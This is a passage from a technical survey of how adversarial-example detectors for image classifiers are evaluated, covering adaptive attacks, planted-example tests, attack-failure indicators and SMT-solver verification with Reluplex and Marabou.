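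MEAD's attackers do not know the detector, a limit that Granese and colleagues state. The counting rule helps them somewhat because it picks whichever version of each image got through, as if someone had prepared a dozen altered versions without knowing the detector and then tried them all. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) adds attacks made with knowledge of the detectors. Even then, an attack outside the pool might get past the detector on images where every attack in the pool failed.

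### Choosing the attacks

A pool of many attacks can still lack variety. Eight of the twelve attacks in MEAD's basic L∞ pool are PGD or its close relative, the basic iterative method, each run with four objectives. Puccetti and colleagues measured how 18,062 adversarial examples differed from the 100 CIFAR-10 images they were made from, and tried to use those measurements to predict whether detectors would flag them. Their approach offers a way to tell which attacks duplicate each other.

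The L-norms, which are the distances L1, L2 and L∞ and the number of altered values (L0), were rarely the best predictors of a detector's verdict. Engineers use other measures to judge how badly compression or noise has degraded a photograph. One of these, PSNR-B, compares the average squared error with the brightness range and adds a penalty for blocky patches. Alone, it predicted MagNet's verdict correctly for 85.2% of images and feature squeezing's for 88.2%, compared with 83.6% and 83.2% for the best single L-norm. Eight image-quality measures together predicted 93.6% and 94.9% of the verdicts correctly, and adding the four L-norms barely changed these figures.

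These percentages are somewhat inflated because all the examples come from the same 100 photographs, so altered copies of one photograph can appear in both the training and the test data. Leaving a whole attack out of the training data is a harder test. Besides failing on Carlini-Wagner, the predictions did poorly for FGSM (64% for MagNet and 68% for feature squeezing) and DeepFool (66% and 71%). They did well for the elastic-net attack (93% and 96%) and for HopSkipJump (94% and 92%), which needs only the classifier's answers.

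If there is time for only a few attacks, this suggests starting with Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and DeepFool, because their results are the hardest to predict from results on the other attacks. The basic iterative method would add little, since its results could be predicted perfectly from the others. But the groups depend on the detectors as well as the attacks. Puccetti and colleagues tested two detectors, MagNet and feature squeezing, and a third might perform very differently on two attacks even if those detectors perform the same on both. The team plans to extend the work to more detectors, classifiers and data sets.

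### Results by attack since 2025

The detectors in MEAD are old, and newer ones might perform more evenly across attacks, as some papers report. *FeatureLens* (2025) trained and tested detectors on every pairing of FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images, and reports strong results with little variation for its best version. The paper describes the 16 pairings as having different attacks in training and testing, but four of them use the same attack for both. The PGD-trained detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also performed well on other attacks, with its best results on AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the easiest of these for a PGD-trained detector because it combines several attacks, including improved versions of PGD.

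*Learning to Verify* (2026) found similar detection rates for three L∞ attacks, including PGD, but the rates for a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit varied between data sets. Testing that detector with all three L∞ attacks therefore showed little more than testing it with one.

In other papers, the differences between attacks are clear. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a detector on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 98.2% against PGD, 97.2% against AutoAttack, 88.8% against Square Attack and 88.0% against FGSM. FGSM, the oldest and simplest of the four, was the hardest to detect. For the detector in *AEGIS* (2026), FGSM was the easiest, at 96.1%, followed by PGD at 94.2%, attacks that alter a patch of the image at 91.0% and geometric distortions at 88.3%. How well an attack fools classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. The summary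 figure in *AEGIS* is an average AUROC of 91.8% over five kinds of attack. If all five succeeded on every image, a pooled AUROC could be no higher than 88.3%, the figure for geometric distortions.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors on FGSM and PGD and tested them on four other attacks. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's hidden-layer values lie from those typical of a class, caught 51% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and between 80% and 90% of the others. MagNet caught 45% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and between 15% and 21% of the others, so which attack was hardest to detect depended on the detector. The paper's own method caught at least 98% of the examples from each attack. In a later test, the Mahalanobis detector did worse when the classifier changed than it had when the attack changed, catching between 10% and 37%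 of adversarial examples made for a different network.

Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, gives enough detail to trace where such differences come from. His detector trains ten small "student" networks to reproduce the hidden-layer values of a larger "teacher" network on normal images, and flags an image if the students disagree with the teacher or with each other. He compared it with three others on four data sets. His score is the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%, so a perfect detector gets 0.2 and guessing gets 0.02. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 4/255, the results were:

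| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ACGAN | 0.053 | 0.155 |
| LID | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.162 | 0.096 |
| Student-teacher | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Altered images the classifier still got right | 55.5% | 5.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector is best against FGSM, and ACGAN is best against PGD. Rojas trained each detector five times and the scores in the table varied by less than 0.01, so random variation does not explain why the best detector changes with the attack.

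Two of the effects of single-attack testing probably contributed to these results. The Mahalanobis detector learned to combine its measurements using FGSM examples, which gives it an advantage in the first column. ACGAN estimates an image's class itself and treats a mismatch with the classifier's label as a sign of an attack. When an attack fails, the classifier's label is still right, so there is little mismatch to detect. Rojas scored all altered images, including the failures, which made up more than half of the FGSM images. If ACGAN did equally well on successful examples from both attacks and no better than chance on the failures, its FGSM score would be about 0.08, which would account for most of the drop from 0.155 to 0.053. MEAD's rule would have excluded the failures, and ACGAN's gap between the two attacks might have been much smaller.

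The best detector also changed between the two attacks on the SVHN house numbers and on ImageNet at the same radius, but not on MNIST, where the student-teacher detector scored nearly perfectly against both. Rojas reports each attack separately. On CIFAR-10 he used 14 combinations of attack, distance and radius, and every detector scored at least 0.156 against one of them. Their lowest scores were 0.063 for Mahalanobis, 0.053 for ACGAN, 0.053 for LID and 0.026 for the student-teacher detector. All but one of these came from PGD with an L2 radius of 0.5 or less, where the changes were small and some attacks failed.

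## Attacks aimed at the detector, and checks that they are strong enough

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an input x′ in the allowed set that meets two conditions at once:

C(x′) ≠ C\*(x) and D(x′) = "normal".

The attacks considered so far aim only at the first condition and meet the second by luck. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector and aims at both. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the evaluator should build the adaptive attack after the designers have fully specified the defence, and the attack must account for any later changes to the defence. The paper also advises running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image, a rule that MEAD later applied to detectors.

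The two conditions can pull in opposite directions. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier gives the wrong class when the sum s is above 1, and the detector raises an alarm when s is above 1.1. An evaluator might add up one term for each condition and have the attack maximise

(s − 1) + λ · (1.1 − s),

where the weight λ sets the importance of avoiding an alarm. If λ is below 1, the total grows with s, so the attack takes the full step and the detector flags the result. If λ is above 1, the total grows as s falls, so the class never changes. If λ is exactly 1, the total is 0.1 everywhere and gives the attack no direction. No choice of λ steers it into the blind strip between 1 and 1.1.

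Maximising the smaller of the two terms works because that quantity peaks at s = 1.05, a sum that three of the four inputs can reach. The undetected rate is 75% with this function and 0% with the weighted total. Both evaluators know everything about the detector and differ only in the function they maximise.

An attack that finds no undetected adversarial example near an input doesn't prove that none exists, because the attack may have been too weak. The undetected rate under an adaptive attack is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that have such an example nearby.

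### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods from seven papers. They ran their own L2 attack for an attacker who did not know the detector existed, one who knew it completely, and one who knew how it was trained but not its parameters. The attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, so they mostly measured how much larger the change had to be to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Without a detector, the average L2 change on MNIST was 2.05.

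| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier (MNIST) | 98.5% detected | 100% success, average change 2.26 |
| Separate network on the pixels (MNIST) | 98% detected | 100% success, average change 2.31 |
| Network on a hidden layer (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected, with 28% of normal images flagged | Average change 0.227, up from 0.169 |
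| Density of hidden-layer values (MNIST) | Detection works, no rate given | Average change 3.81 |
| Random switching-off of units (MNIST) | 75% detected | 98% success, average change 3.68 |
| Blurring the image (MNIST) | 80% of adversarial examples stop working | No increase in the average change |

Metzen and colleagues' detector is the network attached to a hidden layer. It caught 99% of the examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Much of this apparent strength came from the choice of attack, even before anyone designed an attack to evade the detector.

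The other four methods did badly for different reasons. One looked for unusual pixel patterns with principal component analysis, which describes images by their main directions of variation. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of normal digits are almost always zero and ordinary attacks alter them. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images. A second method applied a similar analysis to hidden-layer values, combined with a chain of checks, and flagged 92% of normal MNIST digits as adversarial. A third, a statistical test on whole sets of images, failed to tell 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from normal ones. The fourth reduced each image to a few components before classifying it, but was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence.

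The detector that switches off units at random runs the classifier 30 times, with different units missing each time, and flags the input if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the method that had defeated earlier detectors, but it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the function that the attack was optimising, whose values varied too widely for any one weight to balance its parts. With a better function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt could have reported that the detector caught most adversarial examples from an adaptive attack.

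This detector made attacks harder. The changes needed to fool it were nearly visible on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they were about five times larger than before, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. For the classifier with an extra class, the attacker trained a copy on separate data and made adversarial examples for the copy. These examples fooled the original 98% of the time. Their average change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither model had a defence.

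### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-evaluated thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one, although most of the original papers had already tested their defences with such attacks.

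Five of the thirteen had a detection step. The table gives results for four of them, one of which has two versions. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the attack fails to beat the whole system.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test on the logits | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier that rejects unusual class probabilities | Accuracy stayed above zero even under very large changes | All attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 |
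| Speech detector that compares a partial transcript with the full one | Some attacks failed even with no limit on the changes | All attacks succeeded |
| One detector per class, alongside a classifier | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
| The same detectors acting as the classifier | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |

The noise test is a detector that adds random noise to an input and flags the input if the logits shift too much. Ordinary attacks tend to produce extreme cases, which the detector catches. PGD pushes the classifier to abnormally high confidence, and Carlini-Wagner stops just past the class boundary, where a little noise can change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial examples whose logits resembled those of normal images from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and 0% once the attack also accounted for the noise. It flagged normal images more often than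 adversarial ones.

The speech detector barely increased how much an attack had to change the audio. The median change needed, measured as the largest change to any sound sample, was 46 with the detector and 41 without it, on a scale of 65,536.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the per-class detectors to resist their attacks. The designers had trained these detectors on adversarial examples and tested them with an adaptive attack that had only one flaw. After fooling the classifier, it targeted the detectors for all the wrong classes, which wasted part of its permitted change because only the detector for the class the classifier had chosen could reject the input. Targeting one wrong class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with 5% of normal images rejected.

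Even the 11% figure is empirical rather than proven, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered robust accuracy by only one more percentage point, and they thought a much lower result unlikely.

The fifth detector combines a noise test with a count of the steps that an attack needs to change the classifier's answer. In its original evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another standard loss. These rates normally differ by only a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues traced this unusually large gap to the code, which left out PGD's usual rescaling of each step, so the attack barely changed the input when the classifier was confident.

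"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences it studied, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. When an attack in a new paper fails, readers therefore have to judge whether the detector is good or the attack is bad.

### Planting an adversarial example

One way to find out is to try the attack on a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter a defence so that an adversarial example must exist, then check whether the attack finds one. For a classifier without a detector, the test works as follows:

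1. Take a normal image and draw random points around it, usually 999 inside the allowed set and one on its edge.
2. Run all the points through the classifier and record the values just before its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to give the edge point one label and the normal image and the inner points another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered classifier, starting from the normal image, and record whether it finds any input in the allowed set with the edge point's label.

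The edge point is an adversarial example by construction, because it lies in the allowed set and the altered classifier gives it a different label from the normal image. The alteration changes only the last layer, so anything in the earlier layers that hinders the attack still hinders it. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.

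They also run a random search with a similar number of tries, since a test that random guessing can pass shows little about an attack. To make the test harder, they move the new class boundary closer to the edge point, which leaves a smaller region to find. They tried this with three attacks that had cut one defence's robust accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks scored lower, while the strongest kept a perfect score.

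A test can also be too hard for a good attack to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes. This lets evaluators choose a difficulty that suits their attack, so a score means little without the random search's score at the same difficulty.

### The regular and inverted tests for detectors

In the regular test of a defense with a detector, the evaluator draws edge points until the detector labels one "normal". The attack must then find an input that has the edge point's label and that the detector does not flag. But the designers tuned the detector for the original classes, so it may rarely flag anything in the altered problem. An attack that ignores the detector could then pass.

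The inverted test reverses the detector's verdict. The detector now flags the edge point, and the attack must find an input that has the edge point's label and also raises an alarm. No real attacker wants an alarm, but an attack that accounts for the detector should be able to raise one as well as avoid one.

An evaluator needs both tests because an attack that ignores the detector can still score highly on one of them. Suppose the detector flags a share q of the adversarial examples that such an attack finds. The attack can then score at most 1 − q on the regular test and at most q on the inverted test. If q is 0.02, these limits are 0.98 and 0.02, and if q is 0.98, they are reversed. The two scores add up to at most 1, so they cannot both reach 0.95.

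ML-LOO, a detector based on how much each part of an input contributes to the classifier's answer, fits this pattern. The attack in its original evaluation did not target the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, a total of 0.89. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector. It scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

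The calculation assumes that q is the same in both tests, but q may differ because the planted examples differ. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the input is (0.4, 0.4) and the inner points change neither coordinate by more than 0.1. In the regular test, the planted example is (0.6, 0.45), whose sum is 1.05, and the altered classifier changes class at 1.04. In the inverted test, the planted example is (0.6, 0.55), whose sum is 1.15, and the class changes at 1.14. The detector still flags sums above 1.1.

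| Attack | Regular test | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the full step to 1.2 | Flagged, so it fails | Flagged, so it passes |
| Stops as soon as the class changes | Not flagged, so it passes | Flagged, so it passes |

The second attack passes both tests without using the detector at all. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat passing both as necessary for trusting an attack, but not as proof that the attack is strong. The adversarial examples in the original system may also be harder to find than the planted ones.

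Zimmermann and colleagues applied their tests to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of them detectors, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two, ML-LOO and a classifier trained to resist attacks. The original attack on the classifier had found the planted example on 4% of images. After they fixed a bug in the evaluation code and allowed more steps, the attack found it every time, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

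The tests wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had given it the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake the classifier had made. The test could not expose this error because the altered classifier labels every original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

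Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences also failed the tests. One of them targeted a detector that uses "honeypots", weaknesses deliberately built into the classifier to lure attackers. So an attack can be strong enough to break a defence and still miss many adversarial examples.

### Six signs that an attack has failed

The planting tests work with any kind of attack but do not show what went wrong. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) monitor the attack itself, using six indicators that each point to a particular fault. Their method works only with attacks that use gradients.

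| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by at least 10% on average |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one |
| Incomplete optimization | The best loss so far was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps |
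| Transfer failure | The result fools the model that the attack worked on, but not the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the changes |

For incomplete optimization, "noticeably" means by at least 1% of the range that the best loss has covered. Suppose an attack's loss starts at 5, is 1.2 ten steps before the end and finishes at 1.0. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total decrease of 4, or 5%, so the evaluator should run the attack longer.

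Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the versions of PGD supplied by the four most widely used attack libraries. It would also appear in the two-coordinate example if an attack used the weighted total with λ below 1 and took small steps, because the attack would cross the blind strip on its way to the full step and then return a flagged input.

Transfer failure is the indicator most specific to detectors. It appears when an evaluator attacks the classifier alone and then tests the results on the classifier and detector together, as in the original evaluation of ML-LOO. The last indicator is the failure of an unlimited attack. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace it with a normal one from another class, which would usually pass the detector, so a failure here means the attack is at fault. Tramèr and colleagues had distrusted the speech detector's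 original evaluation for the same reason.

Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on a few inputs before the attack, because either fault would make a full run useless. They check the next three after the attack, and the last if the attack still fails without explanation. Some fixes are mechanical, such as running more steps or returning the best point found. Transfer failure and unconstrained failure call for a new loss function, and they concede that designing one is hard to automate. They warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers.

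### A detector trained against adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* describes a recent detector whose designers assumed from the start that attackers would know about it. The detector uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained on adversarial examples that fool the classifier and are also meant to mislead the verifier. The detector flags an input when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. The designers set the thresholds to flag about 5% of normal images.

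All the attacks in the paper's results target the detector under test, so there is no score under ordinary attacks for comparison. The table gives the bypass rate, the paper's name for the false negative rate. The PGD attacks have an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has an L2 limit of 3.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, PGD | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
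| Verifier, Carlini-Wagner | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Best of four simpler detectors, PGD | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

One of the four simpler detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. Such a detector caught 51% to 90% of the examples from ordinary attacks in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, but in *Learning to Verify*, PGD aimed at the detector got past it every time on CIFAR-10. The detector's AUROC there was 0.55%, far below the 50% of random guessing, because the attack made adversarial examples look less suspicious than almost all normal images. The two papers used different set-ups, so their results are only roughly comparable.

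Training on adaptive attacks accounts for most of the verifier's advantage. On CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The paper's other main idea, "signatures", makes the training examples resemble normal members of the wrong class inside the network. Signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on normal images but made detection worse. Removing them lowered the bypass rate under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%.

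The paper's three L∞ attacks gave similar results, but a stronger attack could still exist, because a poorly chosen loss could weaken all three. The paper also reports that the attacks reached their chosen wrong class at least 96.4% of the time, but this measures only the first condition, fooling the classifier, and does not show how close they came to the best possible result on the second, avoiding an alarm. The 57.2% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a minimum that a better attack could raise.

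## Asking a solver whether an undetected adversarial example exists

When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist. For small networks, a solver can determine whether one does. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver to find the adversarial example closest to a normal image, without including a detector. Joosse later used a solver for the simpler question of whether there is any adversarial example that a detector misses.

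Both projects build on Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver takes variables and conditions on them, and either returns values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. Reluplex accepts linear equations, linear inequalities and ReLUs, which are enough to describe a ReLU network exactly.

### The nearest adversarial example

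One Reluplex query can determine whether a classifier gives a chosen wrong class anywhere within a distance δ of an image. Carlini and colleagues used binary search to find the smallest such distance. They set the lower limit to zero and the upper limit to the distance of an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, then ran the solver at a distance between the two. If it found an adversarial example, they lowered the upper limit, and if it proved that none existed, they raised the lower limit. They repeated this until the limits were less than 0.001 apart, which takes six queries from an initial upper limit of 0.042.

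Their classifier had three layers of 24 units and labelled 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They tried to move ten images into each of the nine wrong classes, which made 90 runs. With the L∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of these before the time limit. On those 38, the nearest adversarial example was 0.038 away on average, compared with 0.042 for the attack's example.

The finished runs were probably the easier ones. The attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 runs, so it must have been about 0.078 on the 52 unfinished ones. For the unfinished runs, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest distance found before time ran out, giving an average of 0.061 over all 90. This is an upper limit, since closer examples may exist in the unfinished runs.

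In many runs the gap was larger than average, with the nearest example 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. The attack had settled in a local minimum, and starting it from random nearby points made little difference, so a tester who relied on random restarts would not have known that it had missed a closer example. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards the solver's example, the attack found that example.

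Such a gap can change the result of a test with a fixed radius. If the radius is 0.04, an attack fails when the closest adversarial example it finds is 0.042 away, even if there is one at 0.038.

Carlini and colleagues used the same measurement to judge a defence. They retrained the classifier on adversarial examples, following Mądry and colleagues, and compared the 35 runs that the solver finished on both versions. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, although in 7 runs the distance fell, by 12.8% on average. No later attack can find a closer adversarial example in these runs, but they cover only a few images and one small network.

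### One question at a fixed radius

Joosse dropped the binary search. He fixed an L∞ radius of 0.002 and had the solver look for an altered input that met conditions on both the classifier and the detector. Write B(x) for the allowed set of a test input x. Then x has a close false negative if some x′ in B(x) satisfies

C(x′) ≠ C\*(x) and D(x′) = "normal",

and a close false positive if some x′ in B(x) satisfies

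C(x′) = C\*(x) and D(x′) = "adversarial".

Each metric is the share of test inputs that have such an x′. If 50 of 200 test inputs have a close false negative, that metric is 25%. A close false negative must meet the same two conditions that an adaptive attack optimizes for, but the solver treats them as requirements, so it needs no weight λ to balance them.

The allowed set for an input x includes x itself. An unaltered input therefore counts as a close false positive if the classifier gets it right but the detector flags it, and as a close false negative if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector lets it through. Joosse drew his 200 test images at random, and his classifier misclassified 4.3% of the MNIST test images, so it may have misclassified about nine of the 200 before any alteration. A researcher who wants to count only altered inputs can leave such images out.

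*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) defines a robust detector similarly. The system must classify x correctly without rejecting it, and must either reject or correctly classify every input within the radius. The second condition means exactly that x has no close false negative. This definition lets a detector reject harmless altered inputs, whereas the close false positive metric counts those false alarms. They would matter if a noisy camera, rather than an attacker, had altered the input.

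Fixing the radius saves a lot of solving time. At the distances above, binary search takes about six queries for each of nine wrong classes, or 54 per image, while checking for a close false negative takes at most nine. But the result no longer gives the distance to the nearest undetected adversarial example. If the solver finds nothing within 0.002, that example could be at 0.003 or at 0.3.

### Building the query

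Joosse's digit classifier has 784 input pixels, 32 hidden units and 10 logits. A small detector network with 10 hidden units receives the classifier's hidden-layer values. For these two networks, the query for a close false negative has six parts.

1. **Pixels.** Each pixel gets one variable xᵢ, so there are 784 of them.
2. **Allowed set.** If pixel i of the original image has the value pᵢ, the query requires pᵢ − 0.002 ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + 0.002.
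3. **Classifier.** Each hidden unit gets two variables, aⱼ for its weighted sum and rⱼ for its value after the ReLU. A linear equation ties aⱼ to the pixels, and a ReLU condition requires rⱼ = max(0, aⱼ). Each logit zₖ needs only one variable, because the last layer has no ReLU.
4. **Detector.** Its inputs are the variables r₁ to r₃₂ from the classifier. Its own hidden units get two variables each, and its two outputs, d(normal) and d(adversarial), get one each.
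5. **Not flagged.** The query requires d(normal) > d(adversarial).
6. **Misclassified.** The solver needs conditions that all hold together, but "the wrong class" could be any of nine. Joosse therefore makes nine copies of the query. The copy for wrong class k requires zₖ to be larger than each of the other nine logits.

Each copy has 880 variables and 42 ReLUs. A close false negative exists if any of the nine copies has a solution, so to rule one out, the solver must prove that none of them does.

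The query for a close false positive needs no copies, because there is only one correct class. It requires that class to have the largest logit and d(adversarial) to exceed d(normal).

If the detector works on the pixels or the logits instead, only its inputs in part 4 change. Even a detector on the pixels has to be in the same query as the classifier and share its pixel variables, so that a single image must both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Two separate queries could return a different image for each condition.

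A linear detector is much simpler to add. It flags an input when w · r + b > 0, where r is the list of hidden-layer values and w and b are fixed by training. The single inequality w · r + b ≤ 0 replaces the detector's variables and ReLUs and the condition in part 5.

The L∞ distance suits this method because it needs only two inequalities per pixel. For the L1 distance, Carlini and colleagues had to add up absolute values, which they wrote as |t| = ReLU(2t) − t. This adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. On the classifier without the defence, only 6 of their 90 L1 runs finished. The L2 distance involves squares, so linear conditions and ReLUs cannot express it exactly.

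### How the solver avoids most case splits

Without ReLUs, the query would contain only linear conditions, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, would usually solve it quickly. Fixing each ReLU as either active (a ≥ 0 and r = a) or inactive (a ≤ 0 and r = 0) also leaves only linear conditions, but the 42 ReLUs above allow 2⁴² combinations, about 4.4 trillion. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex is often fast because it can settle most ReLUs without trying both cases.

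The solver starts by giving every variable a value, even if some conditions fail, and then repairs one failure at a time. Until it is repaired, a ReLU's output variable may not match the value the ReLU would compute from its input variable. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden units with ReLU inputs a₁ = x and a₂ = −x and ReLU outputs r₁ and r₂, and a final output of r₁ + r₂. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the final output is between 0.5 and 1.

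- All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which requires r₁ = 0.5.
- Now r₁ is 0.5 but a₁ is still 0, which breaks the ReLU condition. The solver raises a₁ to 0.5.
- Since a₁ = x, the solver sets x to 0.5. This makes a₂ equal to −0.5, which agrees with r₂ = 0.

Every condition now holds, and the solver never had to split a ReLU into its two cases. In the Reluplex experiments, the solver split a ReLU only after repairing the same pair five times.

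The solver also uses the limits on the pixels to work out limits on each weighted sum. If a sum cannot be negative, its ReLU is active everywhere in the allowed set. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy query that limits alone can settle. Its inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The network computes a₁ = x₁ − x₂, r₁ = ReLU(a₁) and a₂ = −2r₁, then outputs r₂ = ReLU(a₂). The query requires an output between 0.25 and 0.5. Since a₁ is at least 2 − 1 = 1, the first ReLU is active and r₁ is also at least 1. That makes a₂ at most −2, so the second ReLU is inactive, the output is 0, and the query has no solution.

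The solver can settle more ReLUs this way when the radius is small. For a hidden unit with 784 weights of average size 0.1, changing every pixel by at most 0.002 moves the sum by at most about 0.16. If the sum on the original image is 0.5, the ReLU stays active throughout the allowed set. With a radius of 0.1, the sum could move by 7.84, so the solver could settle far fewer units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which uses a different kind of solver, also reports that limits on the input fix a large fraction of the ReLUs.

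Katz and colleagues measured how the radius affects proof time on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice could not change within a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for a radius of 0.025, and just over four hours for 0.1.

When the solver does have to split, each split tightens the limits on other variables. The collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs each, and splitting about 10% of them often settled the rest. To prove one property of 42 networks, Reluplex made 52,080 splits, an average of 1,240 per network, although 300 ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Another property took 1.5 million splits to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more.

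Joosse used Marabou, an open-source solver that began as a new implementation of Reluplex. Its developers have since changed the default repair procedure. The new one, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on that total.

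### An input, a proof or a timeout

If the solver finds an input, anyone can check it by running it through the real classifier and detector. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats such an input as a proof in itself. The check matters most near the edge of the allowed set, where a small rounding error can put a pixel outside the limits. Joosse shows a close false negative and a close false positive for the same handwritten 6, both exactly 0.002 from the original.

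Earlier editions of the yearly competition for neural-network solvers accepted inputs that broke the limits by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that such a tolerance changes the question, so one solver could correctly prove that no solution exists while another returned an input just outside the allowed set, and the judges could have to accept both. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the original limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's outputs with one fixed version of the software. If an output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the solver still gets its points, but the input does not count against another solver's proof.

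The query treats pixels as real numbers, but an 8-bit file stores them in fixed steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, each step is about 0.004, twice Joosse's radius. Saving a found image in such a file rounds its pixels, and the rounded image may no longer fool the classifier or pass the detector. If the real system reads 8-bit files, the tester should check the rounded version.

A solver's answer that no such input exists is harder to check, because there is no input to run. Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to record its proof as a tree. Each fork is a case split, and each branch ends with a set of multipliers that combine the linear conditions into a contradiction. The proof for the fourth input of the two-coordinate example, (0.25, 0.25), needs no forks. The input's allowed set requires x₁ ≤ 0.45 and x₂ ≤ 0.45. Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.9, but the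 classifier outputs class B only if the sum is above 1. A separate program can check such steps without repeating the search. On the collision-avoidance networks, writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

Without such a check, a tester has to trust the solver. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests solvers much as Zimmermann and colleagues test attacks. It provides networks containing 206 planted adversarial examples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. A solver that reports no adversarial example where one was planted is wrong.

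Even a correct proof usually describes a network that computes with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of these calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every solver they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Someone would have to build such a network on purpose, so for an ordinary detector the more likely problem is a score so close to the threshold that rounding changes the decision.

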